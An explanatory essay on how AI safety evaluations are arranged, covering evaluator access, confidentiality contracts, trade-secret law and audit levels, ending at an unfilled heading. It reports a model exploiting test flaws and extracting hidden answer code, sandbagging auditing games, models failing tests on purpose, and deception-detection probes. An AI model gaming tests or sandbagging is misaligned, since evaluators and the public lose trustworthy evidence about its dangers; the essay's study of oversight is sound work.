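# Governance of AI safety evaluation bodies: criticism, confidentiality and external scrutiny

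## Who evaluates AI systems, and how an evaluation is arranged

An AI safety evaluation is an attempt to find out how dangerous an AI system is and how well its safeguards hold. The evaluator may ask a model test questions, give it tasks to do on a computer, try to trick it into giving forbidden answers, or study records of other people's tests. Developers, the companies that train AI models, do much of this work themselves, usually before they release a model. Since about 2023 they have also let outsiders take part, including nonprofit research groups, government institutes, and specialists in biology or computer security. Academics and journalists test released products without asking permission.

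The case for outside evaluators begins with the developer's stake in the result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that the company deciding whether a model is too risky to release is also competing on capability, speed and market position, which puts pressure on its safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early. Carmakers and food producers face stricter outside checks than AI developers, which mostly admit outside evaluators by choice, under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

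### Testing a model, reviewing an argument, auditing a company

Suppose a developer announces that its new model gives a beginner no real help with making a biological weapon, and that filters block any dangerous answers the model could still produce. A tester would question the model with the filters on and then off. A reviewer would read the developer's risk report, which argues how dangerous its models are and why its safeguards suffice, and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The reviewer might find, for example, that the developer tested knowledge of textbook microbiology, when the hard part of building a weapon is the laboratory work. An auditor would examine the company, checking whether the filters run on every product and whether the person named in its safety policy approved the release.

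People loosely call all of this "evaluation". Brundage and colleagues use that word for anything that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming that one particular claim is true. They define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims by a qualified party, which assures others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Unlike a test, then, an audit needs a claim or standard to check against and readers who can rely on the result.

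Test scores are less precise than they look. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range to expect if the evaluator repeated the test with different but similar questions, is 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

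A reviewer may find a developer's safety argument inadequate. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read the argument together with non-public material and judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. That judgment leaves open whether the risk is in fact low. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, explains that documents show a safeguard's design, but a reviewer who never tests the system may not learn how the safeguard performs under attack.

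Full audits of AI developers are still largely a proposal. Brundage and colleagues sketch four levels of assurance and put the best current practice at the lowest, where the auditor leans heavily on what the company provides. At the highest level an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they think the top two levels are not yet feasible. (Several of these authors work for organisations that evaluate developers, which is worth bearing in mind when they call for more of it.)

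### The participants

A developer's own staff can examine a model most closely. They can test it during training and run experiments that almost no one else can. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its staff retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked outsiders to criticise the method instead of repeating the work because few organisations outside the major labs have the necessary infrastructure. The outsiders' comments led to changes in the final procedure. But internal teams cannot supply a disinterested opinion. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through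 Better Third Party Evaluations* that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

External evaluators use tests that the developer did not design, and they can compare several companies. METR measures what AI agents can do on their own and studies whether developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims and hides them from the people overseeing it. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures a model's knowledge of work with viruses. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. None of the four companies could have examined its rivals' internal models this way. Some external evaluators are embedded, meaning that they work inside a developer under their own contract terms, with access close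 to an employee's. External evaluators cannot compel access, so a developer can decline if it dislikes the terms.

Government institutes can combine such testing with secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation in the government's science and technology department, says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. According to the think tank CEPA, it has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test models before release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the institute's attack team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team passes what it finds to the company, which tries to fix it. The institute does not license anything. When it was new, the trade association techUK (2024) described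 it as a source of early warnings, not a regulator, and said it would keep its methods confidential and publish selected results.

The American counterpart developed within NIST, the US standards agency, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements allow for testing in classified settings. Few private evaluators could get such versions or test in such settings. The public learns little about the results. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and an Associated Press story of November 2026, carried as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), reported that the White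 House had centre officials reporting to it informally. ABC News's version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Consortia write methods that several organisations can share, and they do so with more authority than any single company or institute could. Their membership varies. The Frontier Model Forum consists of developers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) is made up of nine countries and the European Union. In other consortia, developers work with auditors or researchers under common rules.

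Public researchers have no contract with the developer, so they need nobody's approval to publish. They also test the product that people use. But they see only that product, and a developer may keep its most capable model for internal use or give some customers a version with fewer guardrails. METR also sometimes evaluates models without the developer's involvement. Of the 15 model evaluations listed on its website, three had no company involvement, and all three were of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR had a partnership with the developer for the other twelve.

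### One engagement from start to finish

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out on 26 June 2026, is a useful example because METR (2026) disclosed its terms openly.

An engagement begins by setting its scope, which covers what the evaluator will examine, when, and for how long. The developer has more influence over the scope because it owns the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce a useful signal, which leaves that judgement to the developers. The scope can limit criticism even if nobody suppresses it, because questions outside the scope go unanswered. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR focused on what the model could do and gave less attention to whether it could be trusted, because it considered capability the tighter limit on catastrophic risk at present.

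The evaluator and the developer then agree on confidentiality terms. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with outside assessors. Under those terms, anything an assessor produces by using an unreleased model, including the assessor's own results, is OpenAI's confidential information. Evaluators also have their own secrecy rules. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, and at the most restricted end its researchers refer to unreleased models only by codenames. An evaluation that neither side announces may have no public record.

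The developer then grants access. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual restraints. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, which is the text the model generates while working toward an answer, and it received written answers to a questionnaire. Limited access tends to make a model seem safer than it is, because an evaluator who receives an early version, or who cannot get past the safeguards, may miss some of the model's abilities.

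METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) at which a model succeeds half the time, but it did not consider any of its results robust. The model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had run on the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted such attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it discarded them. METR still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

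An evaluator can soften its own criticism while drafting. METR has acknowledged that in the four-company exercise it sometimes left out unflattering remarks that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. It also said that its need for good working relations with the companies had influenced its judgement calls, including how hard to resist redactions.

The draft then goes to the developer, which can correct errors, respond to findings and catch any secrets that have slipped in. This review can also give the developer some control over what is published. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol text before METR could post it. The informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential material, and METR reports that it didn't change any conclusions or the tone because of their review. Legally, however, OpenAI could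 have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and only the informal understanding restrained it.

Redaction, the removal of particular passages, is milder. After METR's earlier report on GPT-5, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed what was missing: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of this had affected the conclusions. Readers of such a statement know that something is missing, but they have to take the evaluator's word for how much it matters.

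A finding can be dropped even at the point of publication. Companies in the four-company exercise could withdraw silently at any time before they approved the use of their non-public information, so readers of the published report cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and left.

### When the evidence is the secret

The benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with METR illustrate a difficulty in all these arrangements. The scores helped support a conclusion about risk, so anyone checking that conclusion needs them. If OpenAI keeps them private, readers must take that step of the argument on trust. But a developer can have honest reasons for keeping such information private, for example because competitors might learn from it. The Canadian department also accepts withholding test material that would help someone build a weapon or show an attacker how to defeat a model's safeguards. It accepts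 withholding test questions too, because published questions end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. METR itself thinks it reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental leaks.

A company hiding a bad result could offer the same reasons, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. The developer may have reason to withhold the evidence that outsiders need to check a conclusion. The Canadian department's answer is to disclose less to the public and more to governments or other trusted bodies. That seems right, but it helps the public only if the trusted body is free to speak up when something is wrong.

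The word "auditor" misleads people because they assume that a model that has passed an audit was properly checked by a qualified party that would have warned others of any danger. Some people took METR for an auditor after its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, though it could not promise a proper check or a warning. METR replied that it had never meant to claim it had audited anything, and that nobody should regard either model as audited. Its access was inadequate, since it could not retrain GPT-4 and never received the version that OpenAI released. It had also worked under confidentiality agreements, with neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its results would inform the decision to release.

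METR's role has grown since then. In the earlier statement, its top priority was the science of evaluation. METR now describes its mission as discovering and publishing evidence about advanced AI's capabilities, its risks, and how well countermeasures work, and on its front page it gives its purpose as informing the public. It refers to assessments, reviews and investigations, but does not call itself an auditor on either page. Some of its terms have also improved, since the companies in the four-company exercise had no right to approve the final report. Even so, METR warned readers not to treat its work on GPT-5.6 Sol as "robust formal oversight". That work came close to an audit in one respect, because METR judged the model against a danger threshold in OpenAI's own safety framework and found that the model did not reach it. If METR had found the opposite based on non-public information,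 OpenAI could have stopped it from saying so.

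## What counts as commercially confidential

Nearly everything inside a company is non-public. A contract like METR's with OpenAI can cover all of it, but trade-secret law covers much less. A developer that calls information commercially confidential may mean that a court would protect it, or only that the developer would rather not publish it.

### The legal definition

Most countries share a basic definition of a trade secret because they belong to the same treaty, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS). Article 39 sets three conditions. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot easily get it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The European Union's Trade Secrets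 Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), repeats these conditions almost word for word. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act is similar, and specifies that the information must be valuable because it is not known to others who could profit from it.

A combination of information can be secret even if every part of it is public. A list of a hundred websites might qualify if nobody else knows that those hundred make unusually good training data together. But much valuable information does not qualify. A good safety result, for example, is worth money to a developer mainly when customers hear about it, so its value does not come from secrecy.

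The protection is also weaker than a patent's. The owner can act against someone who steals the secret or breaks a promise to keep it, but not against a rival who works it out independently. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, EU law allows people to learn a secret by studying or testing a product on public sale. So a researcher who discovers something about a released model by prompting it has generally not misappropriated a trade secret, even if the product's terms of use forbid it.

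Article 5 of the directive also sets out exceptions. A court must dismiss a trade-secret claim against someone who was exercising the right to freedom of expression and information, or who revealed misconduct to protect the general public interest. Workers may pass secrets to their representatives where the representatives need them, and the last exception covers protecting other legitimate interests that the law recognises. An evaluator who exposed a developer's lies to a regulator could probably rely on the misconduct exception, but one who disclosed that a model was more dangerous than anyone had expected might not be able to, since the developer may have done nothing wrong.

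American law has a narrower exception. Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code gives immunity to an individual who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It also covers disclosures in court documents filed under seal. It does not cover disclosures to a newspaper, and it offers little protection to someone reporting a danger that no law forbids.

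### Information that is sensitive for other reasons

Commercial confidentiality is the wider practice of withholding business information, whether or not it meets the legal test. It rests mostly on contracts, which is how OpenAI can claim even an assessor's own results as confidential, even if they would be of no use to a competitor.

Some information is dangerous if it leaks, such as a prompt that reliably gets round a model's safeguards, even though competitors may have no use for it. The public would bear most of the harm, and compensating the developer would not undo it. Personal data also needs separate treatment, because users whose conversations appear in a test have their own rights, and the developer's willingness to publish would not be enough.

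Trade secrets can be hard to distinguish from information that is merely embarrassing. The preamble to the EU directive treats information as commercially valuable if its unlawful disclosure is likely to harm the holder's business or financial interests, and a developer could argue that bad publicity does that. But the preamble also calls for a legitimate interest in confidentiality. It seems sensible to ask how the loss would occur. A developer has some basis for a trade-secret claim if a rival could use the information to build a better product, but a much weaker one if customers would leave because they had learned the truth about the developer's product.

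### The argument for withholding

Developers seldom set out their case for secrecy at length, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did so in January 2026. A California law known as AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of the data they train on, and xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked a federal court to stop the state from enforcing it. The general argument for withholding a piece of information, of which xAI's is an example, has four premises:

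1. The information is valuable because it is secret.
2. Disclosure would destroy that value.
3. The loss would cause real harm.
4. No narrower disclosure would serve.

xAI argues that its data is valuable because it is secret, and gives the example of a model trained on legal documents. Many developers would collect these from court websites. A developer that also thought of less obvious sources might build a better model, but would lose that advantage if rivals learned where to look. xAI makes similar claims about the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. It also describes how it protects this information, including through confidentiality agreements and access that expires when a project ends.

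This shows how such information could be valuable, but not that xAI's is. The company may use much the same data as everyone else. According to the law firm Jones Walker, its competitors OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted their summaries "without apparent difficulty". CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) also objects that xAI claims other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own proprietary information. xAI has a fair answer to this, because it wants to protect its choice and mixture of data, and American courts accept that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret. It could also argue that its rivals simply had less to lose by publishing their summaries. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) thinks xAI would probably have to prove this by showing that its own disclosures would differ materially from theirs.

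A company that publishes a trade secret loses its legal protection, whereas an inventor who publishes a patent keeps the patent. AI companies often have only trade-secret law to rely on, as Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, probably can't be copyrighted because no human wrote them, and much of the industry's progress comes from know-how that is hard to patent.

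But a disclosure gives the secret away only if it is detailed enough. In its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), LASST, a nonprofit that supports California's law, compares the required summary to an ingredient label and points out that developers need not hand over datasets, algorithms or source code. Knowing the ingredients isn't enough to make the product. xAI replies that its competitors already know how to build models, so a rival with the money and skill to use a new source needs only its name. It adds that a rival that learns the size of xAI's datasets can work out what its own are missing. I think xAI's reply holds for a little-known source but not for a broad category such as "publicly available web pages".

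S.T.O.P. (2026), an advocacy group that joined LASST's brief, notes that xAI has already complied with the law with no apparent damage to its business. This is weak evidence, since xAI says it published only a limited summary that left its secrets out. A better reason to doubt that disclosure would do real harm is that industries have regularly described new disclosure rules as an attack on trade secrets, as Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* recalls. A judge can therefore infer very little from the complaint alone. xAI counters that companies will not spend heavily on new methods if they cannot keep the results. Musser adds a harm that would also affect users, since even general information about how a developer collects data can help an attacker plant material online that makes the trained model misbehave.

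Even if the first three premises are all true, they may justify nothing more than keeping the information off the public internet. A developer could publish a range instead of a number, or show the details to a court or regulator. It could also remove the sensitive passages and publish the rest, as happened with METR's Anthropic assessment. Developers can reply that every additional reader could leak the information, and that governments sometimes use information for purposes other than the one they collected it for. In a dispute that reached the US Supreme Court in 1984, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency had used one pesticide company's confidential data when considering its competitors' products. These risks are a reason to choose the recipient carefully and restrict what it may do, but it is hard to see how they could justify showing the evidence to nobody.

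### Trying the definition on four examples

Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations. A rival that knows this figure and the model's test scores can estimate how efficient the developer's methods are, so the figure may well have value as a secret, unless outsiders can already work it out from the hardware and training time. But the developer could say publicly that the total was above 10²⁶ and give the exact number only to a regulator. The public would learn that the model was among the larger ones, and competitors would learn little they could not have guessed.

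Now suppose the same model fails a safety test, giving forbidden help in 40 of 100 attempts to get round its safeguards. The prompts that worked are security-sensitive. The design of the filter that failed might be a trade secret, because the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, on which most American state trade secret laws are based, accepts that knowing what does not work can be commercially valuable. The failure rate has a much weaker claim to confidentiality, because competitors can't use it to build anything and it is what readers of the developer's risk report most need to know.

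A staff survey is less clear-cut. Suppose 200 researchers at an AI developer report how much AI tools speed up their work, and the median answer is "twice as fast". The answer matters for safety because AI that accelerates AI research could leave less time to notice and fix problems. Individual replies are personal data. A breakdown by task could show competitors where to invest, so it is arguably a trade secret. The median shows that the tools are useful but not how to build them. The developer might worry that a high figure would alarm regulators or that a low one would disappoint investors, but neither worry makes the figure a trade secret. It could more reasonably worry that staff will be less candid next time if they expect to see the results in the news, but publishing only the median would largely address that.

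The hardest example is a new training method that produces equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power. It easily meets the legal definition. There are both commercial and safety reasons to keep it secret, since publishing it would help the developer's competitors and might also put dangerous capabilities within reach of groups that could not previously afford them.

This strengthens the case for keeping the method from the public, because the safety reason would remain even if a court rejected the trade-secret claim. It also makes the developer's motives harder to check. When a company publishes a safeguard that rivals can copy, it gives up an advantage, which is some evidence that it cares about safety. Withholding a profitable training method involves no such sacrifice, and a company that cared only about profit would also withhold it and have good reason to exaggerate the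 danger.

Outsiders can learn more from decisions where commercial and safety concerns would lead the developer to different choices. If the developer licenses the method to paying partners with few precautions, it evidently does not think the method too dangerous to share. If it refuses to show the method in confidence to a government institute with good security and no commercial interest, the safety explanation becomes less convincing, though fear of a leak could still explain the refusal. Neither would prove the developer's motive. Even a sincere safety reason for withholding the method would not justify withholding everything connected with it, such as the results of tests on the model it produced.

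### How courts have weighed such claims

The leading European case began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman known in the court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The national data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency answered that a trade secret excused it from saying more than it already had. It lost in court in 2019, disclosed nothing further, and then persuaded the enforcing authority in Vienna that it had done enough.

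CK went back to court, where the judges saw clear signs that the agency's explanation was false. The information it had given her showed very good credit standing, the opposite of the assessment that had lost her the contract. A court-appointed expert thought she would need the formula, the values it assigned to her and some comparable scores to check the agency's account. The Austrian court asked the EU's highest court whether she was entitled to all of this, and what should happen if some of it was a trade secret.

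In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the complainant, CK, had a right to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data. A complicated formula alone would not satisfy that right, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever access would compromise a business secret.

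The ruling takes the decision away from the company that benefits from secrecy. It does not guarantee disclosure, because the court did not decide whether the agency's formula was a trade secret or rule that CK should see it. The ruling also does not directly help someone who wants to check an AI safety evaluation, because CK's right came from EU data protection law and concerned an automated decision about her. The procedure would suit safety evidence well, but another law would have to require it.

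In the United States, companies can also argue that a disclosure law takes their property. The Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and in the 1984 pesticide case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as property. Musser knows of only one case, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a court struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets. The statute was a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas, and the two judges in the majority disagreed about the reason for striking it down. Musser suggests that legislators could reduce the risk by offering arbitration over compensation and by making no promise of secrecy when companies submit information. Making no promise may help a law survive in court, but it would do little to reassure a developer worried about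 what the government will do with its secrets.

xAI made this property argument against AB 2013, which came into force on 1 January 2026. The law lists 12 topics that a summary must address, including the sources of the data, its approximate size and any cleaning. xAI also argued that the law was too vague and that it violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, by forcing the company to speak. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described the industry in general instead of its own practices. It had not even alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, and its complaint conceded that many companies' datasets overlap.

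Describing a secret precisely in a public document would give it away, but courts can accept evidence under seal, so this risk does not excuse a company from being specific. The ruling was also preliminary, and xAI can still try to prove its claim with better evidence.

The free-speech argument came closer to succeeding. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on it, but that was not enough to suspend the law. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, roughly meaning information that helps people decide what to buy, and applied a moderately strict test. On appeal, the company, now called SpaceXAI, wants the strictest test, while LASST wants the more lenient one that courts use for factual product labels. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company could endanger other laws, including California's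 SB 53, which requires developers to disclose information about their safety testing. The campaigners it quotes, who support the other side, expect the company to lose.

xAI asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court on 18 November 2026 to reverse Bernal's decision, and the court had not published a ruling by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). California can enforce AB 2013 in the meantime. If the judges decide the appeal on free speech grounds, they could block the law without deciding whether xAI's information about its training data is a trade secret.

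## What evaluators may see, and how both sides keep their secrets

Evaluators who sign a confidentiality agreement can examine a developer's trade secrets without publishing them, so secrecy need not prevent outside checks. But the developer still chooses which secrets to show. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators tend to get limited use of the model, little technical information (often with no way to verify it), and days instead of weeks to finish.

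### What access consists of

Researchers commonly sort access by how far inside a model an evaluator can look. With black-box access, the evaluator sends questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, or permission to fine-tune it, which means training it further on the evaluator's own examples. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect and change everything inside the model, including its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model produces an answer.

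Suppose an evaluator asks a model how to grow a dangerous virus and gets a useless reply. The model may lack the knowledge, a filter may have blocked the answer, or the model may have been trained to refuse. It may also have recognised the test and failed on purpose. The evaluator can check for a filter by having the developer switch it off, and for trained refusal by testing a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse. The model's chain of thought may show that it failed on purpose. If it doesn't, the evaluator could fine-tune the model on a few correct answers. A jump in its score would suggest that it already had the knowledge. Each check needs separate permission, and an evaluator with none can report only that the reply was useless.

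The number of attempts an evaluator can make also matters. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator limited to 300 has a 74% chance of never seeing it (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). Log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each successive word, let the evaluator calculate the chance of a particular reply without waiting for it to appear. Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box access and warn that someone who has them may be able to work out details of the model's size and design.

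Much of what an evaluator needs lies outside the finished model. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training, show how a behaviour developed. Training data shows what the model had a chance to learn. The developer's own test results can reveal something the evaluator missed. However, the developer may share only a one-sentence summary of them, as when OpenAI assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Decision logs and staff interviews can show whether a company follows its written policies.

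Time is another limit. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is long enough to run existing tests but seldom long enough to design a new one or repeat one that broke. Computing power can also be a limit, since a thorough test of an AI agent may involve thousands of long runs.

Developers have reasons to be careful about what evaluators see. A helpful-only model would be useful to a criminal, and an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think familiar precautions would deal with most of the risk. Evaluators can study a model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, and they can read sensitive documents on site, using accounts that expire. Brundage and colleagues borrow another precaution from company mergers,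 the "clean team", whose members see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

### Access levels and assurance levels

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks the developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to clarify the term.

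AL1 gives an evaluator black-box access, including to helpful-only versions, checkpoints and the chain of thought, with the ability to switch filters off. The developer also describes its safeguards in some detail and its training data in outline. At this level, an evaluator can rule out little beyond the obvious dangers that ordinary questioning brings out. AL2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and an account of how the developer ran its own tests, so the evaluator is less likely to miss a hidden ability. AL3 adds full white-box access, a detailed breakdown of the training data and the complete internal test reports, which would let an evaluator check the developer's published results. Even at AL3, an evaluator could only reduce the chance of missing a dangerous ability, not eliminate it.

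Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring at least AL1, though they acknowledge that it is open to other readings. They think developers could offer AL2 today, and they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Every level includes at least 20 business days, which the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations, so it is a little odd that they describe evaluators at AL1 as too short of time to design their own tests. The week that evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would not have met even AL1.

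These levels describe what an evaluator can learn about one model, whereas the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues (AAL-1 to AAL-4) describe how much confidence an audit can give about a company. That confidence also depends on how long the audit lasts, whom the auditor can question and how much the auditor accepts without checking.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could find | What could still escape |
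|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of test logs, incident records, staff from several departments | Sloppy practice; policies that staff ignore; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
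| AAL-3, high | Several years; internals of every model, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in cryptography |

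From AAL-2 upwards, the auditor relies less on the company's word. For instance, it reruns a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model it examines is the one customers get. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are for readers who think the company might lie. White-box access to one model would not reassure them, because the company could have secretly trained another. An auditor could look for a hidden model by checking how the company used its computing power. If its chips did 100 units of work and its declared projects account for 70, the auditor should ask what the other 30 were used for.

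Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as auditors in other fields can. Otherwise, a company could avoid bad findings by refusing access.

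### What more access buys

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only query a model see too little. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, give two of the reasons. There are far too many possible prompts to try them all, so the result depends on which techniques the evaluator uses. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present.

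*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an earlier "auditing game" in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, and the team that could only send queries did not. The result supports Casper's argument, but one game with so few teams is thin evidence.

Britain's AI Security Institute ran a similar game on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. One team trained five models, some to underperform under certain conditions and the rest as decoys with harmless quirks. Another team tried to tell them apart, and the institute studied ten detection methods. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, whereas fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration consistently restored full performance.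 Fine-tuning sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score does not prove that a model was. But for an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, recovering the ability may matter more than proving the deception. It is not yet known whether fine-tuning works as well on a model that learned to sandbag without anyone training it to.

In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much different kinds of access help an auditor. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do an audit task in the auditor's place. They varied how much of the target model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and its size, which stood in for the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

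The first task was to estimate unfairness, measured as the gap between a model's average outputs for two groups. If a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the gap is 0.15. Across 1,650 small models, giving the probe access to more of the internals reduced its average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Using a larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and making more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense, because an auditor can see a model's outputs without access to its internals.

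In the second task, the developer cheated by answering some queries with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. The probe had to detect these substitutions in 1,500 small models. Its score, AUROC, is the chance that it rates a random substituted response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no outputs stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score behind each answer raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. The total, roughly 0.69, is better than guessing but far from reliable. A developer willing to swap answers might also fabricate the internal numbers, although Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder to do convincingly.

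The third task, detecting lies, used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each layer further back added 0.01 or less. With only text and word probabilities, the probe scored 0.90 using 3,000 transcripts. Adding one hidden layer raised that to 0.98, and even 100 transcripts were then enough for 0.92. Making the probe 25 times larger hardly helped.

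These high scores came from testing the probe on the kinds of lies it had trained on, which the researchers had mostly produced by instructing a model to deceive. On new kinds of lies, the average score for a probe with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure changed its usual answer, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probe had learned quirks of its training examples.

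Goyal and colleagues conclude that different kinds of access are partly interchangeable, so a developer that refuses to reveal a model's internals could offer more queries or computing power instead. Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind can replace another. The lie-detection results are closer to their view: for three of the four models (Mistral was the exception), thirty times as many transcripts did not quite make up for one missing layer. Substitution seems fair for testing what a model does, such as how often its filters fail, but would be inadequate for finding out whether the model or its developer is hiding something.

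The experiment has limits. The models in the first two tasks had only five input features, none of the tasks measured a dangerous ability, and the experiment did not test the value of fine-tuning, staff interviews or documents. The paper's contour charts also show the best of the 64 runs as scored on the test data, so they somewhat overstate how well an auditor with one attempt should expect to do.

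### What the Hugging Face investigation left out

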